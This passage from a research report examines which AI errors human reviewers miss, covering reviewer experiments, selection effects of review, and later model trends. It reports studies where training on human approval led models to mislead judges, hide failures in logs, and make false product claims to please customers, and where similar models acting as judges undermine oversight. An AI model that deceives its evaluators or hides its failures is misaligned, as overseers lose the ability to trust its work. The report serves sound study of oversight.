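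Some omissions may be especially hard for people to catch because part of the information is still in the note. In Fox and colleagues' clean notes, about a third of the facts they mapped appeared in more than one place. A doctor may leave an examination finding out of its proper section but still refer to it in the conclusion, and a reader who sees it there could easily think the note covers it. The best of the eight model judges did no better than chance on such notes, and nobody has published a figure for people.

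Both omissions and false statements can be human-like or alien. Forgetting to warn a patient about a rare complication is human-like, since a busy doctor might do the same. When Fox and colleagues tested three commercial AI systems that write notes from consultations, two of them recorded a physical examination in notes of telephone calls. This false statement is alien because few doctors would record an examination they could not have done, but it looks normal in a medical note, and a doctor signing a stack of notes might not remember which patients had phoned. Comparing omissions with false statements therefore does not settle whether human-like or alien errors are harder to catch.

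### How harshly people judge strange misses

Müller (2025), in *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, varied how human-like an AI's errors were. In the first of three experiments, 33 participants watched 48 short image sequences of people near railway tracks, in which a simulated AI had highlighted everyone it detected in red. The AI found everybody in a third of the sequences, missed someone who was hard to see (perhaps far away or partly hidden) in another third, and missed someone in plain sight in the rest. Müller calls the first kind of miss plausible and the second implausible. This report calls them human-like and alien in place, respectively.

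Participants rated the AI's performance from 0 to 100. The average was 95.0 when it found everyone, 66.2 after plausible misses and 53.9 after implausible ones. People judged implausible misses more harshly, but most of the drop in ratings came from missing anyone at all. Dreyfuss and Raux similarly found that trust in a chatbot fell more after unreasonable answers. However, Anthis and colleagues found no significant difference in what people would bid to use a tool that failed on simple tasks.

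The ratings do not show which of the AI's misses people would have overlooked. Participants saw the original image beside the highlighted one and had been told to look for people the AI had missed, so the errors were easy to notice. Their written explanations mentioned a miss in 62.7% of trials, and about 66.7% of the sequences contained one, so participants must have noticed nearly all of the misses. The task would be very different for a guard who has to watch for such misses during a long shift without a second image to compare.

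Danger affected the ratings more than plausibility did. Müller told participants that the AI could only detect people and could not judge risk. They still gave the AI an average of 36.3 for a plausible miss on the tracks close to the train, and 81.9 when the missed person was far away and off the tracks. When the missed person was on the tracks close to the train, participants even rated implausible misses slightly better (44.9) than plausible ones. If human-like and alien errors differ in how much harm they could do, a comparison of reactions to them may reflect the potential harm rather than the type of error.

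Kates and colleagues' experiment is still the best available comparison that tests detection directly. Physicians noticed a line from *Doctor Who* far more often than a misplaced sentence about pupils. The experiment varied how absurd the error was, but it had no human-like error for comparison. Both errors were alien, because no competent radiologist would have put either sentence where it appeared.

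### What else could explain a difference

No published experiment appears to have varied how human-like errors are, kept their severity the same and measured whether reviewers catch them. This seems true of code review, proof grading and fact-checking as well as medicine. For legal work, Williams finds that existing studies measure how often AI tools fail, but not how serious the failures are or how easily people detect them. Studies of evaluators misled by models trained on human approval compare models rather than kinds of error. Comparing miss rates from different experiments would not isolate the effect of human-likeness, because the experiments also differ in several other ways.

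Deference is the most obvious reason reviewers miss wrong AI output. A reviewer who defers to the AI will miss an error whether it is human-like or alien. Whether the adviser is a machine seems to matter little. Sánchez cites an experiment that gave physicians the same wrong advice, labeled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. The advice harmed their accuracy about equally under both labels. So the large effects in the experiments on mammograms and written cases may reflect how people respond to any confident advice when they are unsure.

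Task difficulty can distort the comparison. Some AI errors count as human-like because they occur on tasks people find hard, and reviewers are likely to find those tasks hard too. Suppose reviewers miss 60% of the errors in difficult calculations and 30% of those in easy ones. Human-like errors would look harder to catch, but reviewers might miss any error in a difficult calculation just as often, however bizarre.

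Two experiments with identical errors could reach opposite conclusions if their time limits differ, because time determines how much of the work reviewers can read closely. Qazi's physicians had an average of 12.5 minutes for each case, while Kates's had three minutes for each report.

The experiments also contain far more errors than most real work. The AI was wrong on 12 of the last 40 mammograms (30%), three of Qazi's six cases (50%) and four of Biro's 18 drafts (22%). Sánchez points out that the mammography figure is far above the error rate of systems in clinical use. Since people catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare, miss rates in practice could be higher than in these experiments. Reviewers will probably also trust a tool more after it has been right a thousand times than after ten.

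A change in frequency may affect what reviewers are willing to flag as well as what they notice. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening* raises the possibility that radiologists who read a list of cases with more cancers than usual unconsciously lower their threshold for calling something suspicious. They would then catch more cancers but also recall more healthy women.

A catch rate can be very misleading without a count of such false alarms. One of the model judges that Fox and colleagues tested flagged 40.3% of the notes with omissions, a respectable rate compared with that of Biro's physicians, but it also flagged 31.8% of the notes with nothing wrong.

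### An experiment that would compare the two kinds of error

A decisive experiment would vary the place, content and presentation of errors separately, while keeping their severity about the same. It would need a task with a known right answer and steps of different difficulty. Payroll would work, and many people are familiar enough with it to be competent.

Suppose an employee earns £21 an hour and has worked 14 ordinary hours and 12 hours on public holidays, which the contract pays double. It is easy to copy the hourly rate onto the line for ordinary hours, but harder to work out the holiday rate from the contract, and many people would assume it is one and a half times normal pay.

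| Step | An error people make | An error people rarely make |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the hourly rate (easy) | £12, with the digits swapped: £126 underpaid | £13: £112 underpaid |
| Working out holiday pay (hard) | 1.5 times the normal rate: £126 underpaid | 1.53 times the normal rate: £118 underpaid |

All four errors cost the employee a similar amount. The rows differ in where the error occurs, and the columns in what the error is. To determine which errors are human-like, researchers should first ask a separate group of payroll clerks to prepare the payslips unaided, and record which steps they get wrong and what wrong answers they give, rather than rely on their own judgement.

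To vary the presentation, each error would appear in two versions, one with a note of doubt such as "rate to be confirmed" and one without, making eight kinds of error in all. The same notes should also appear beside some correct figures, about as often as the clerks in the first group were unsure of an answer they had got right. Otherwise, reviewers would soon learn to find errors by looking for the notes.

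The researchers would not tell reviewers whether a person or an AI had prepared the payslips, because reviewers who knew might defer to the AI or look for the errors they expect from it. Strange errors could still reveal the author, so the researchers should ask reviewers afterwards who they thought it was. They could tell each reviewer in a second group, at random, that the author was a colleague or an AI, to measure how much the label changes what reviewers catch. Most payslips should be correct, and reviewers should get the same amount of time for each.

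The two positions make different predictions. If shared misconceptions matter most, reviewers will miss a wrong holiday multiplier of 1.5 more often than one of 1.53, and the difference will be largest among those who believe that holidays earn time and a half. A short test of payroll rules would identify those reviewers, and giving it after the review would avoid providing a hint. If looking in the wrong places matters most, reviewers will miss errors in the hourly rate more often than errors in the holiday pay, whatever the wrong number is. They will also miss errors more often when the output shows no sign of doubt about them.

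Both predictions could be correct, because they concern different comparisons. If so, it would be useful to know how large each effect is, and whether the effect of content appears mainly in the steps that reviewers read closely.

Researchers could find out why reviewers missed an error by showing it to them again on its own and asking whether the figure is right. A reviewer who accepts it again lacks the knowledge to catch it or has a misconception that makes it look right. One who spots it immediately had the knowledge but didn't use it. Eye tracking could show whether that reviewer looked at the figure the first time.

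The experiment would have to be larger than those done so far. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between miss rates of 50% and 40%, it would need about 385 judgements of each kind, or 770 in total. If each reviewer saw all eight kinds of error once, among many correct payslips, that would take roughly 100 reviewers, and somewhat more because one person's judgements tend to be similar. Biro's 20 physicians made 80 such judgements. Testing whether content matters more in one place than another would take about four times as many reviewers for an effect of the same size.

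None of the errors in the table is absurd. An hourly rate of "Tuesday" would also be alien, but most reviewers would see it at once, and payroll software would probably reject it. The experiment should include a few errors like this and report them separately, because averaging them with the £13 error would make alien errors that blend in seem easier to catch than they are.

A hospital could get part of the answer more cheaply from its own cases. Amoei and colleagues propose an audit that compares clinicians' errors with a model's on the same patients, followed by a second round in which the clinicians use the model. The hospital could divide the model's errors into those on cases that clinicians alone usually get wrong and those on cases they usually get right, then compare how often clinicians accept the errors in each group when they see the model's answer. This would test only the effect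 of which cases the model gets wrong, and the two groups would still differ in difficulty. But it would use real errors at their real frequency. Amoei and colleagues know of no hospital that has published even the first step.

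## How training and review select the errors that remain

In most of these experiments, the researchers supplied the errors directly. An AI error that reaches a reviewer at work has usually passed earlier checks, such as the human ratings used to train the model, automated tests or another reviewer. Each check removes some errors and leaves others, which changes the mix that the next reviewer sees.

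### What a filter leaves behind

This change in the mix is a selection effect. *Heterogeneity's Ruses* (Vaupel and Yashin, 1985) illustrates the effect with a hypothetical food market. Shoppers buy the best tomatoes first, so the ones left by evening are mostly poor, and the price falls during the day. An anthropologist sees the price fall and wrongly concludes that tomatoes spoil quickly, though they hardly change from hour to hour.

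Reviewers similarly remove the errors that are easiest to notice. Suppose a document contains 50 human-like errors and 50 alien ones, and each review pass catches 30% of the remaining human-like errors and 80% of the remaining alien ones.

| | Human-like errors | Alien errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before review | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| After one pass | 35 | 10 | 45 |
| After two passes | 24.5 | 2 | 26.5 |

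The human-like share of errors rises from half to 92% after two passes. If the catch rates were swapped, 92% of the remaining errors would be alien. Review leaves a larger share of whichever kind reviewers are worse at catching, so this selection effect alone is not evidence of which kind that is. Anyone who argues that the surviving errors must be human-like because review has removed the strange ones is assuming that strange errors are easier to catch.

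If reviewers missed human-like and alien errors at the same rate, an even mix of the two would stay even after review. The remaining errors would still tend to be those that are hard to notice for other reasons, such as appearing late in a long document.

The overall catch rate also falls from one pass to the next, even though both reviewers are equally good at catching each kind of error. The first catches 55 of 100 errors, and the second catches 18.5 of the remaining 45, or 41%. A manager who compared only these rates might wrongly conclude that the second reviewer was careless. Vaupel and Yashin make the same point about oil, which took more and more drilling to find over the last century. Geologists may have been getting better, but the easiest and biggest fields had been found first. A company that installs an automatic checker ahead of its human reviewers should expect the reviewers'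 catch rate to drop, even if their work is as good as before.

### Why a second pass catches less

Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, worked out how much a repeated check is worth. They adapted the earlier mathematics of programs that fail on the same difficult inputs. If two passes are equally good and independent for any given error, then

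share of errors missed twice = (average miss rate)² + variance of the miss rates

The variance measures how much errors differ in difficulty. In the example, reviewers miss 70% of the human-like errors and 20% of the alien ones, an average of 45%. If every error were equally hard to catch, two passes would leave about 20 of the 100 errors (0.45²). They leave 26.5 because the variance of 0.0625 adds about six more. An error that got past the first reviewer is probably one of the difficult ones, so the second reviewer is more likely to miss it too.

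A different kind of check can do much better. If the second pass caught 80% of the human-like errors and 30% of the alien ones, seven of each would remain, or 14 in total. That is fewer than the 20 expected if all errors were equally hard, because each check tends to catch the errors the other misses. Littlewood and colleagues show that this can happen when two methods target different types of fault. An editor who has read a report for sense might therefore gain more from having someone look up every figure than from a second reading.

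Errors of the same kind also differ in difficulty. Suppose that half of the 50 human-like errors match beliefs that every reviewer holds, so nobody catches them, while reviewers catch 60% of the other half. The average catch rate is still 30%, but two passes leave 29 human-like errors instead of 24.5. More reviewers with the same beliefs would never get the number below 25.

### How training differs from review

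Reviewing finished work only removes errors, provided the reviewers don't add any. Hard-to-catch errors may become a larger share of those that remain, but their number cannot rise. Training on human approval also changes what the model writes next, so it can replace an error people would catch with one they wouldn't.

In RLHF, developers usually train a separate reward model to predict which outputs people will prefer, then adjust the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. The language model can raise its score by being correct or by looking correct, but if it can't learn the task, it can only do so by looking correct.

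Suppose a model answers 100 hard questions and makes 60 errors, of which 40 are clumsy and 20 are polished. Suppose also that reviewers catch 90% of the clumsy errors and 30% of the polished ones. The table shows two possible results of training.

| | Before training | Only appearance improves | Accuracy improves too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clumsy errors | 40 | 10 | 10 |
| Polished errors | 20 | 50 | 20 |
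| Escaped errors | 18 | 36 | 15 |
| Miss rate | 30% | 60% | 50% |

If training improves only the appearance of the model's output, the model makes as many errors as before and reviewers miss twice as many. If training also improves accuracy, the miss rate still rises, but reviewers miss fewer errors in total. A higher miss rate after training therefore does not prove that the training did harm.

The danger is greater when raters see only part of what happened. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) analyses simple cases in which an AI agent installs software and the rater sees only a log of the results. Training can then favour an agent that hides its failures, because the rater overestimates how well it did. It can also favour an agent that fills the log with unwanted detail so that the rater does not underestimate it.

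### An early test with human judges

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training models to win human approval makes their errors harder for people to catch. It used two models with about 7 billion parameters each, both small and outdated by current standards. One chose between two answers to questions about long passages and argued for its choice. The other wrote Python programs to solve algorithmic problems.

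For the reading task, the researchers trained the model separately with two reward models. One had learned from people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other from votes on Chatbot Arena, where users compare two chatbots' answers. For the programming task, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model. People in a pilot had mostly checked programs by running a few simple tests, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem.

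People then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which. The 35 judges of the reading task, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes for each answer and could consult the passage. The ten students who judged programs had ten minutes for each and could run the code. The table gives the miss rate, the share of wrong outputs that the judges accepted, which Wen and colleagues call the false positive rate.

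| Task and source of reward | Before training | After training | Increase (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% | 24.1 |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% | 23.5 |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 18.3 |

Wen and colleagues give the increases as 24.1% and 18.3%, but these are percentage points. In relative terms, the miss rate rose by 59% on the reading task and 62% on programming. These rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong cannot explain the rise. People approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the outputs after training, although accuracy barely improved. The judges had not become lazier, since they used the full three minutes on the reading task both times and spent slightly longer on the programs written after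 training.

Before training, the reading model's arguments sometimes started out supporting one answer and ended up supporting the other, or relied on invented evidence that had nothing to do with the question. After training, its arguments were consistent and its invented evidence was convincing. The errors looked more human-like because they read like the work of someone who had understood the passage.

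In programming, the students often began by looking for code that would fail on unusual inputs, for example by reading past the end of a list. This mistake is common among programmers, but the model made it less often after training. Its incorrect programs also became harder to follow, with more tangled logic and fewer of the small functions programmers use to divide up their work. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the student wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The program from before training had passed 58.3% of the full set, but its clear layout made the mistake easy to find.

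The reading errors came to look more like competent human work and the programming errors less like it, and both changes made the errors harder to catch. Training on approval can make errors look familiar, but it can also make them obscure if that gets them past the judges.

### Criticism of the experiment

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found serious problems with the reading task. The training software cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question, and the reward models were not given the passages. When a model cannot find the right answer and the reward model cannot recognize it, training can teach the model little except how to sound convincing. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, their models gave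 the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

They then repeated the training with full passages, a newer model that reasoned before answering, and a general reward model that could see the passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. So the missing text explains much of the difference, but the newer model or the added reasoning probably explains some of it.

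Chandna and colleagues repeated only one of the three set-ups, and their corrected model made fewer errors. They did not ask people to judge the results, so nobody knows whether the remaining errors are harder for people to catch. The result may resemble the last column of the invented table, where reviewers miss a larger share of the errors but fewer errors get past them.

The criticism is weaker for programming. The software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense code. But the critics write in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the criticism on the forum LessWrong, that they would be somewhat surprised if this accounted for most of the effect.

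The original researchers reply in the same post that common training software often cuts off long texts, and that they withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose because people with limited time cannot check long documents either. Their paper had mentioned neither choice. The reading result is therefore best understood as showing what can happen when whatever approves an answer cannot check it. It provides little evidence of how often ordinary training has this effect. The critics do accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

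*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) later found a similar change in what a shopping assistant told customers. The assistant was a small Llama model, tested before and after training for immediate customer satisfaction, with another language model standing in for the customers. When the assistant had no information about a feature that the customer wanted, it claimed that the cheapest product had the feature 20.9% of the time before training and 84.5% afterwards. When its information showed that the product lacked the feature, the rate rose from 11.8% to 67.9%.

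The researchers also estimated what the model "believed" from the probabilities it gave to possible answers. Those estimates changed much less than its claims did, so the false claims did not come from a misconception. They resemble a salesperson's exaggerations. The experiment counted the false claims, not how many of them people missed, but a customer who can't see the product's specifications has little chance of catching them.

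### Whether approval makes errors less alien

Bowkis and colleagues apply this reasoning to AI agents that do safety research. Some of this research involves what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One example is deciding how much a laboratory test reveals about a model's behaviour in the world. Training on human feedback makes work on these tasks appear correct to the people judging it. Since their approval does not reliably show that the work is correct, the errors that remain will resemble those that people miss. Continued training could make them harder and harder to spot.

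This depends on raters making the same mistakes consistently. If raters approve of bad work at random, training becomes less effective but doesn't favour any particular error. Some of their mistakes may be random in this way. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) secretly swapped people's preferences between pieces of text, and they failed to notice 91% of the swaps. People who don't notice such a swap evidently have little grasp of why they preferred one text, but that doesn't mean they all overlook the same flaw. The argument also requires later reviewers to miss the same errors as the raters. A specialist may easily catch an error that raters from outside the field missed.

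Bowkis and colleagues also argue that AI agents make alien mistakes. This is compatible with the claim that training on approval leaves the errors people miss, provided that people also miss alien errors in places where they don't look. The two claims are in tension only if people mainly miss errors that resemble their own, as the first position in the debate holds. Training should then leave mostly human-like errors, and AI errors should become less alien over time.

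Raters see how a model's work is presented, so training on their ratings can shape its presentation thoroughly. But they can penalize an error only if they look where it occurs and recognize it as wrong, and they never see its cause. An error can therefore come to look like competent human work while its content and cause remain alien.

The file name scheming_test.py, for example, could reveal a test to the model being tested. Raters who like descriptive names might prefer code that uses it, and training would then encourage the mistake. The elementary false steps in polished proofs, which Tao blamed partly on training, are another example.

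The two claims can both hold because not all alien errors look strange. Raters probably mark down absurd errors, such as advice to eat rocks, and training then makes them rare. The alien errors that remain would mostly be the kind that blends in. In the earlier example, the reviewer who skims the easy steps missed 19% of absurd errors and 64.5% of alien errors that blended in. If a model began with equal numbers of each, that reviewer would miss about 42% of its alien errors. Removing all the absurd ones would raise the miss rate to 64.5%, although the reviewer would miss fewer alien errors in total. A training penalty on errors that people find unintelligible could have the same effect.

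No experiment has tested this account directly. Wen's programming results offer some support, since training reduced a common human slip that the students knew to look for. But the reward came from two simple tests, and the researchers did not classify the remaining errors as human-like or alien. A better test would compare a model's errors before and after training on approval. One group of people would judge how strange each error looks in context, and another would judge how likely a competent person would be to make it. If the account is right, training should make the errors look less strange but not much more likely to come from a person.

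### Feedback that does not depend on approval

Training can also reward something other than approval, which may remove errors that a casual reviewer would miss. Wen and colleagues tried this by rewarding the reading model only for choosing the right answer and the programming model only for passing every test. Accuracy rose, and the miss rate increased much less than it had with the original rewards. Nothing had trained the reading model to persuade, so its arguments were often unconvincing, which helps a reviewer when the answer is wrong. Many judges answered that they were unsure.

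Later outcomes can serve the same purpose. *RLHS* (2025), from the same group as the shopping experiment, compared two assistants. One was trained on ratings given straight after the conversation, and the other on ratings given after the simulated customer had seen a simulated outcome, such as whether the television they bought had the resolution they needed. The outcome did not depend on what the assistant had said, so the second assistant could not improve its rating by raising false hopes.

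Two hundred people then shopped with one of two assistants, the first trained on immediate ratings and the second on results. Right after the conversation, people rated the two almost the same, at 3.74 out of 5 for the first and 3.69 for the second. Once buyers learned whether the product met their requirements, the ratings were 2.65 and 3.71. The regret rate, based on whether buyers chose to return the product, was 64% for the first assistant and 23% for the second. Training on results had made the second assistant more honest, but people could not tell which assistant was misleading them until they saw the results.

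Specialist raters can help in a similar way by marking down mistakes that laypeople accept. But every source of feedback selects for the errors it misses, such as misconceptions shared by the specialists' whole field or mistakes that tests don't cover. Wen's programming model also learned from tests, but only the two simplest, and it learned to write programs that passed simple tests and failed harder ones.

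Errors that tests miss may be easy for a person to catch. A program could pass every test of its output and still store customers' passwords where anyone can read them. A programmer reading the code might notice this at once. In that case, tests and human review would complement each other, like the two different checks that left only 14 errors.

Feedback from outcomes works best when mistakes are discovered soon and do little damage. Bowkis and colleagues recall that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the luminiferous aether, a substance that supposedly carried light. Physicists gave it up only after Michelson and Morley's experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905, but the error did little harm in the meantime. An AI developer who wrongly concludes that a powerful system is safe may learn of the mistake only after releasing it, when the harm could be catastrophic. Bowkis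 and colleagues therefore think that safety research cannot rely on later outcomes to remove the errors that its reviewers miss.

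## How the balance changes as models become more capable

Older and newer models differ in more than feedback. Newer models are usually larger, learn from more data and reason for longer before they answer, and people give them harder work. Some of these changes remove human-like errors, some remove alien ones, and others affect the reviewer rather than the model.

### Human-like errors that came and went

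Hagendorff and Fabi (2023), in *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models*, gave a series of models 200 questions that tempt people into a particular wrong answer. In one, a rice cooker and a food processor cost $200 together, and the food processor costs $40 more than the rice cooker. People tend to subtract $40 from $200 and say the rice cooker costs $160, but it costs $80. Fifty of the questions, like the Moses question, contained a false assumption, such as that whales have gills.

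The researchers measured whether errors were human-like in content by separating the wrong answers that people typically give from all other wrong answers. GPT-1, GPT-2 and a similar early model gave atypical answers 80.8% of the time on average. The latest version of GPT-3 gave the typical human answer to 83% of the questions, even though it had learned the facts needed to reject every false assumption. The human-like errors then nearly disappeared, with ChatGPT answering 79.5% of the questions correctly and GPT-4 answering 97%.

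At first, errors became both rarer and less human-like. Only 13 of GPT-3's 179 wrong answers were not human-like, compared with at least 19 of ChatGPT's 41, because ChatGPT miscalculated in problems about exponential growth. GPT-4 made six errors, too few to show a trend, and four of them were human-like.

Hagendorff and Fabi think the most likely explanation is that OpenAI had trained the newer models to work through problems step by step. A reviewer tempted by the $160 answer would have had the most trouble with GPT-3, which was neither the weakest model nor the strongest. Similarly, larger versions of GPT-3 repeated popular myths more often than smaller ones, but later models mostly avoid them.

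Models still make human-like errors on other questions. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (Studdiford and Lupyan, 2026) tested 142 people and 46 models on everyday situations. In one, a bowl of soup is on the table and Ali turns on the stove. The soup gets colder, because it isn't on the stove, but both people and models often chose "warmer".

People were right 71% of the time, and the model whose errors best matched theirs, a version of Google's Gemma 4, was right 61% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 were right 90% and 87% of the time, but their errors matched people's less closely. Some of that mismatch is inevitable, because a model that gets nearly everything right makes few errors that could match people's.

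In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) studied harder tasks, using puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. For each wrong answer, they searched for a short program that would produce it. They found one for about half of the errors they examined, both for people and for recent open models.

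The programs showed that people and models made similar errors. Both tended to settle on a rule that was too simple or explained only some of the examples. For instance, one person's answer fitted a rule that picked the rightmost object instead of the least common one. That rule worked for the first two examples but not the third, so a reviewer who checked only the first two would also accept it. However, the search started from the correct solution and changed a few lines, so it was best at finding errors close to the right answer. The half of the errors it could not reproduce may include stranger ones.

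A model's size alone seems to make little difference to how human-like its wrong answers are. In *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?*, the smallest and largest models favoured the wrong answers popular with students to a similar degree.

These results show no steady trend. A model that masters one set of questions stops making human-like mistakes on it, but its errors on harder questions can look human again. Newer models should therefore be less likely to repeat a misconception that reviewers hold, but when one does, those reviewers are no more likely to notice than before.

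### Fewer blunders, but not only on hard questions

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, found that models had not improved on easy questions first. If they had, reviewers could eventually have stopped checking those and concentrated on the hard ones. The researchers tested 32 models released between 2020 and 2023 on sums, anagrams, geography, science questions and practical tasks such as rearranging a timetable. They also estimated what share of people would expect to fail each question.

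All the models did worse on questions that people find harder, so their errors fell partly where people's would. But they also failed on some of the easiest questions. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on questions of medium and high difficulty. It showed no clear gain on easy ones, except in science, where it got almost everything right up to medium difficulty.

This pattern changes the mix of errors. Suppose a model makes 80 errors on hard questions and 20 on easy ones, and its successor makes 30 and 15. The successor is better at both, but a third of its errors are on easy questions, which reviewers check least, up from a fifth.

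Zhou and colleagues also found that obvious failures gave way to plausible ones. The older models often produced text that was not an answer, so nobody could mistake it for a correct one. Models trained to follow instructions gave more correct answers, but also gave wrong answers where the older models had given none. By GPT-4, non-answers had almost vanished.

The researchers then asked people, mostly non-experts, to judge whether models' outputs were correct. People rarely accepted wrong answers to easy sums or to a fairly wide range of anagrams, both of which are simple to check. On the other tasks, they reliably caught errors at almost no level of difficulty. They recognized hard questions as hard but still accepted many wrong answers to them. This supports both positions, since reviewers missed errors both where they had reason to expect them and where they did not.

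The study did not include models that use tools or reason at length, as the leading ones now do. These models still make mistakes, but experts find those mistakes less obvious. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested five AI agents on 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. With web access, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46. The other three solved between 21 and 34.

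Some of the weaker agents' errors would have been obvious to an expert. Two agents, for example, took formulas for a five-dimensional spacetime from a paper and applied them unchanged to a four-dimensional problem. Opus's errors were subtle. In one case, it used the starting values from a relevant paper instead of the ones the problem specified. A physicist in a hurry might do the same, and a reviewer who knew the paper would find the values familiar.

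In *PHYRD* (2026), a test of whether models can reproduce and extend published physics, a stronger model also made different kinds of error from a weaker one. GLM, a Chinese open model, made 47 errors in reproducing results, of which 29 were calculation mistakes. The stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, made 31 errors, of which 20 were incomplete derivations or conclusions. A reviewer can check a calculation by redoing it, but can't do this for a step the model left out.

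Giving models tools had a similar effect. Across 209 pairs of answers, calculation errors fell from 123 to 67, while conceptual errors rose from 70 to 75. Calculation errors, which a reviewer could find by checking the arithmetic, therefore fell from 64% to 47% of the combined total.

An uneven model can also do worse in practice than one that is no better on any question, because people choose which tasks to give it. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with two hypothetical models. The first can do only arithmetic. The second can also do multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which students learn first. After asking a few questions, a user gives the first model only arithmetic and assumes that the second can do all three. If the user gives the second model equal amounts of each, it gets a third of its work wrong, while the first gets none wrong. Seeing a model solve a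 difficult problem could mislead a reviewer in the same way.

### Errors that repeat and errors that vary

A reviewer who doubts an answer can ask the model again, but this helps only if the second answer is different. One faulty model might say Sydney every time a reviewer asks for the capital of Australia, while another might say Sydney, Perth or Canberra at different times.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured the difference by giving models the same task at least 30 times. They divided the error into two parts:

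error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of a model's error that repeats across attempts, and variance is the part that changes. The researchers defined incoherence as variance divided by total error, so it is 0 for a model that always makes the same errors and 1 for a model whose errors are entirely inconsistent.

Consistent errors are not necessarily human-like. If asked for the capital of Australia, a model that always answered "Auckland" would be as consistent as one that always answered "Sydney", a common human mistake, but its error would be much stranger. However, a misconception absorbed from training data should appear fairly consistently, so errors that vary a lot are probably not copied misconceptions.

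Hägele and colleagues found that errors were less consistent on tasks where the model reasoned or acted for longer. This held for every model they tested, including Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini. In a family of open models with up to 32 billion parameters, larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest ones, although the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

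*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) found that, on science questions, inconsistent errors became much rarer as models grew, but the number of errors that a model repeated every time stayed about level or rose slightly. This fits the result for easy questions if most of the science questions were easy for the larger models.

If a larger model's errors are more likely to repeat, asking it the same question again would catch a smaller share of them. Suppose a small model makes 60 errors that vary between answers and 20 that repeat, while a larger model makes 15 that vary and 20 that repeat. Asking again could expose at most 75% of the small model's errors and 43% of the larger one's. The 20 repeated errors would look more trustworthy after the second answer because it would match the first.

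On long, difficult tasks, more of the errors vary between attempts, so a second attempt is more likely to expose them. But repeating a week of an agent's work is expensive, and some actions cannot be undone. Reviewers also learn less from each error they find, because a warning about the last mistake is of little use if the model makes a different one every time. Schneier and Sanders see this difficulty in alien errors.

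### Models that fail together

A reviewer can ask a different model instead of asking the same one again. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that this may help less as models improve. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model's answers with those of models in the same group from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes.

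Like error consistency, their measure adjusts for chance agreement, but it also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability each model assigned to every option. Similarity was only slightly greater on harder questions, so shared difficulty does not explain most of the trend. The trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions.

More recently, *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* found that models from different families gave identical wrong answers to the hardest questions. The errors were concentrated in questions about changing scientific knowledge and questions that required calculating probabilities from evidence. Shared training texts may be the cause, but the study could not establish this.

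Neither study shows that models are becoming more like people. Models could all share an error that no competent person would make. In the earlier comparison with physicians, models' wrong answers matched one another more often than they matched physicians' wrong answers. Goel and colleagues mention earlier research in which image classifiers that learned from more data made mistakes more like people's, but they did not test this for language models.

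Human-like and alien errors are both harder to catch when a reviewer relies on a second AI that is similar to the first. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' answers without seeing the correct ones. The judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. If two models tend to miss the same errors, the second may approve a flawed draft, and the reviewer may mistake that approval for independent support.

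If models from different companies fail on the same questions, people who review the work themselves have one advantage, because they can use what they have learned about where one model goes wrong to check another.

### Work that reviewers struggle to judge

As people give models harder tasks, the reviewer's own knowledge becomes less reliable. When Chandra and colleagues marked the physics problems, they at first thought Astra had got several more wrong. The experts who had set those problems then looked more closely and found subtle errors in their own solutions. Astra's answers were right.

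Suppose a physicist and a model each solve the same 100 problems, and the model gets two wrong while the physicist gets six others wrong. When the physicist checks the model's answers against their own, they will find eight disagreements, six of which come from their own mistakes. If they always trust their own answer, they will correct two errors and introduce six. If they accept the model's answer whenever they can't quickly find a fault in it, they may miss the model's two errors.

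A reviewer in this position has to investigate each disagreement, which can be slow. *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* (2025) notes that human experts often have to work out a long solution in detail themselves before they can spot a logical error in a model's version. Astra's solutions cost less than $3 each on average, while an expert would need about a day to repeat a typical one. Few organizations would pay for that much checking, so reviewers are more likely to judge the solution by how it reads.

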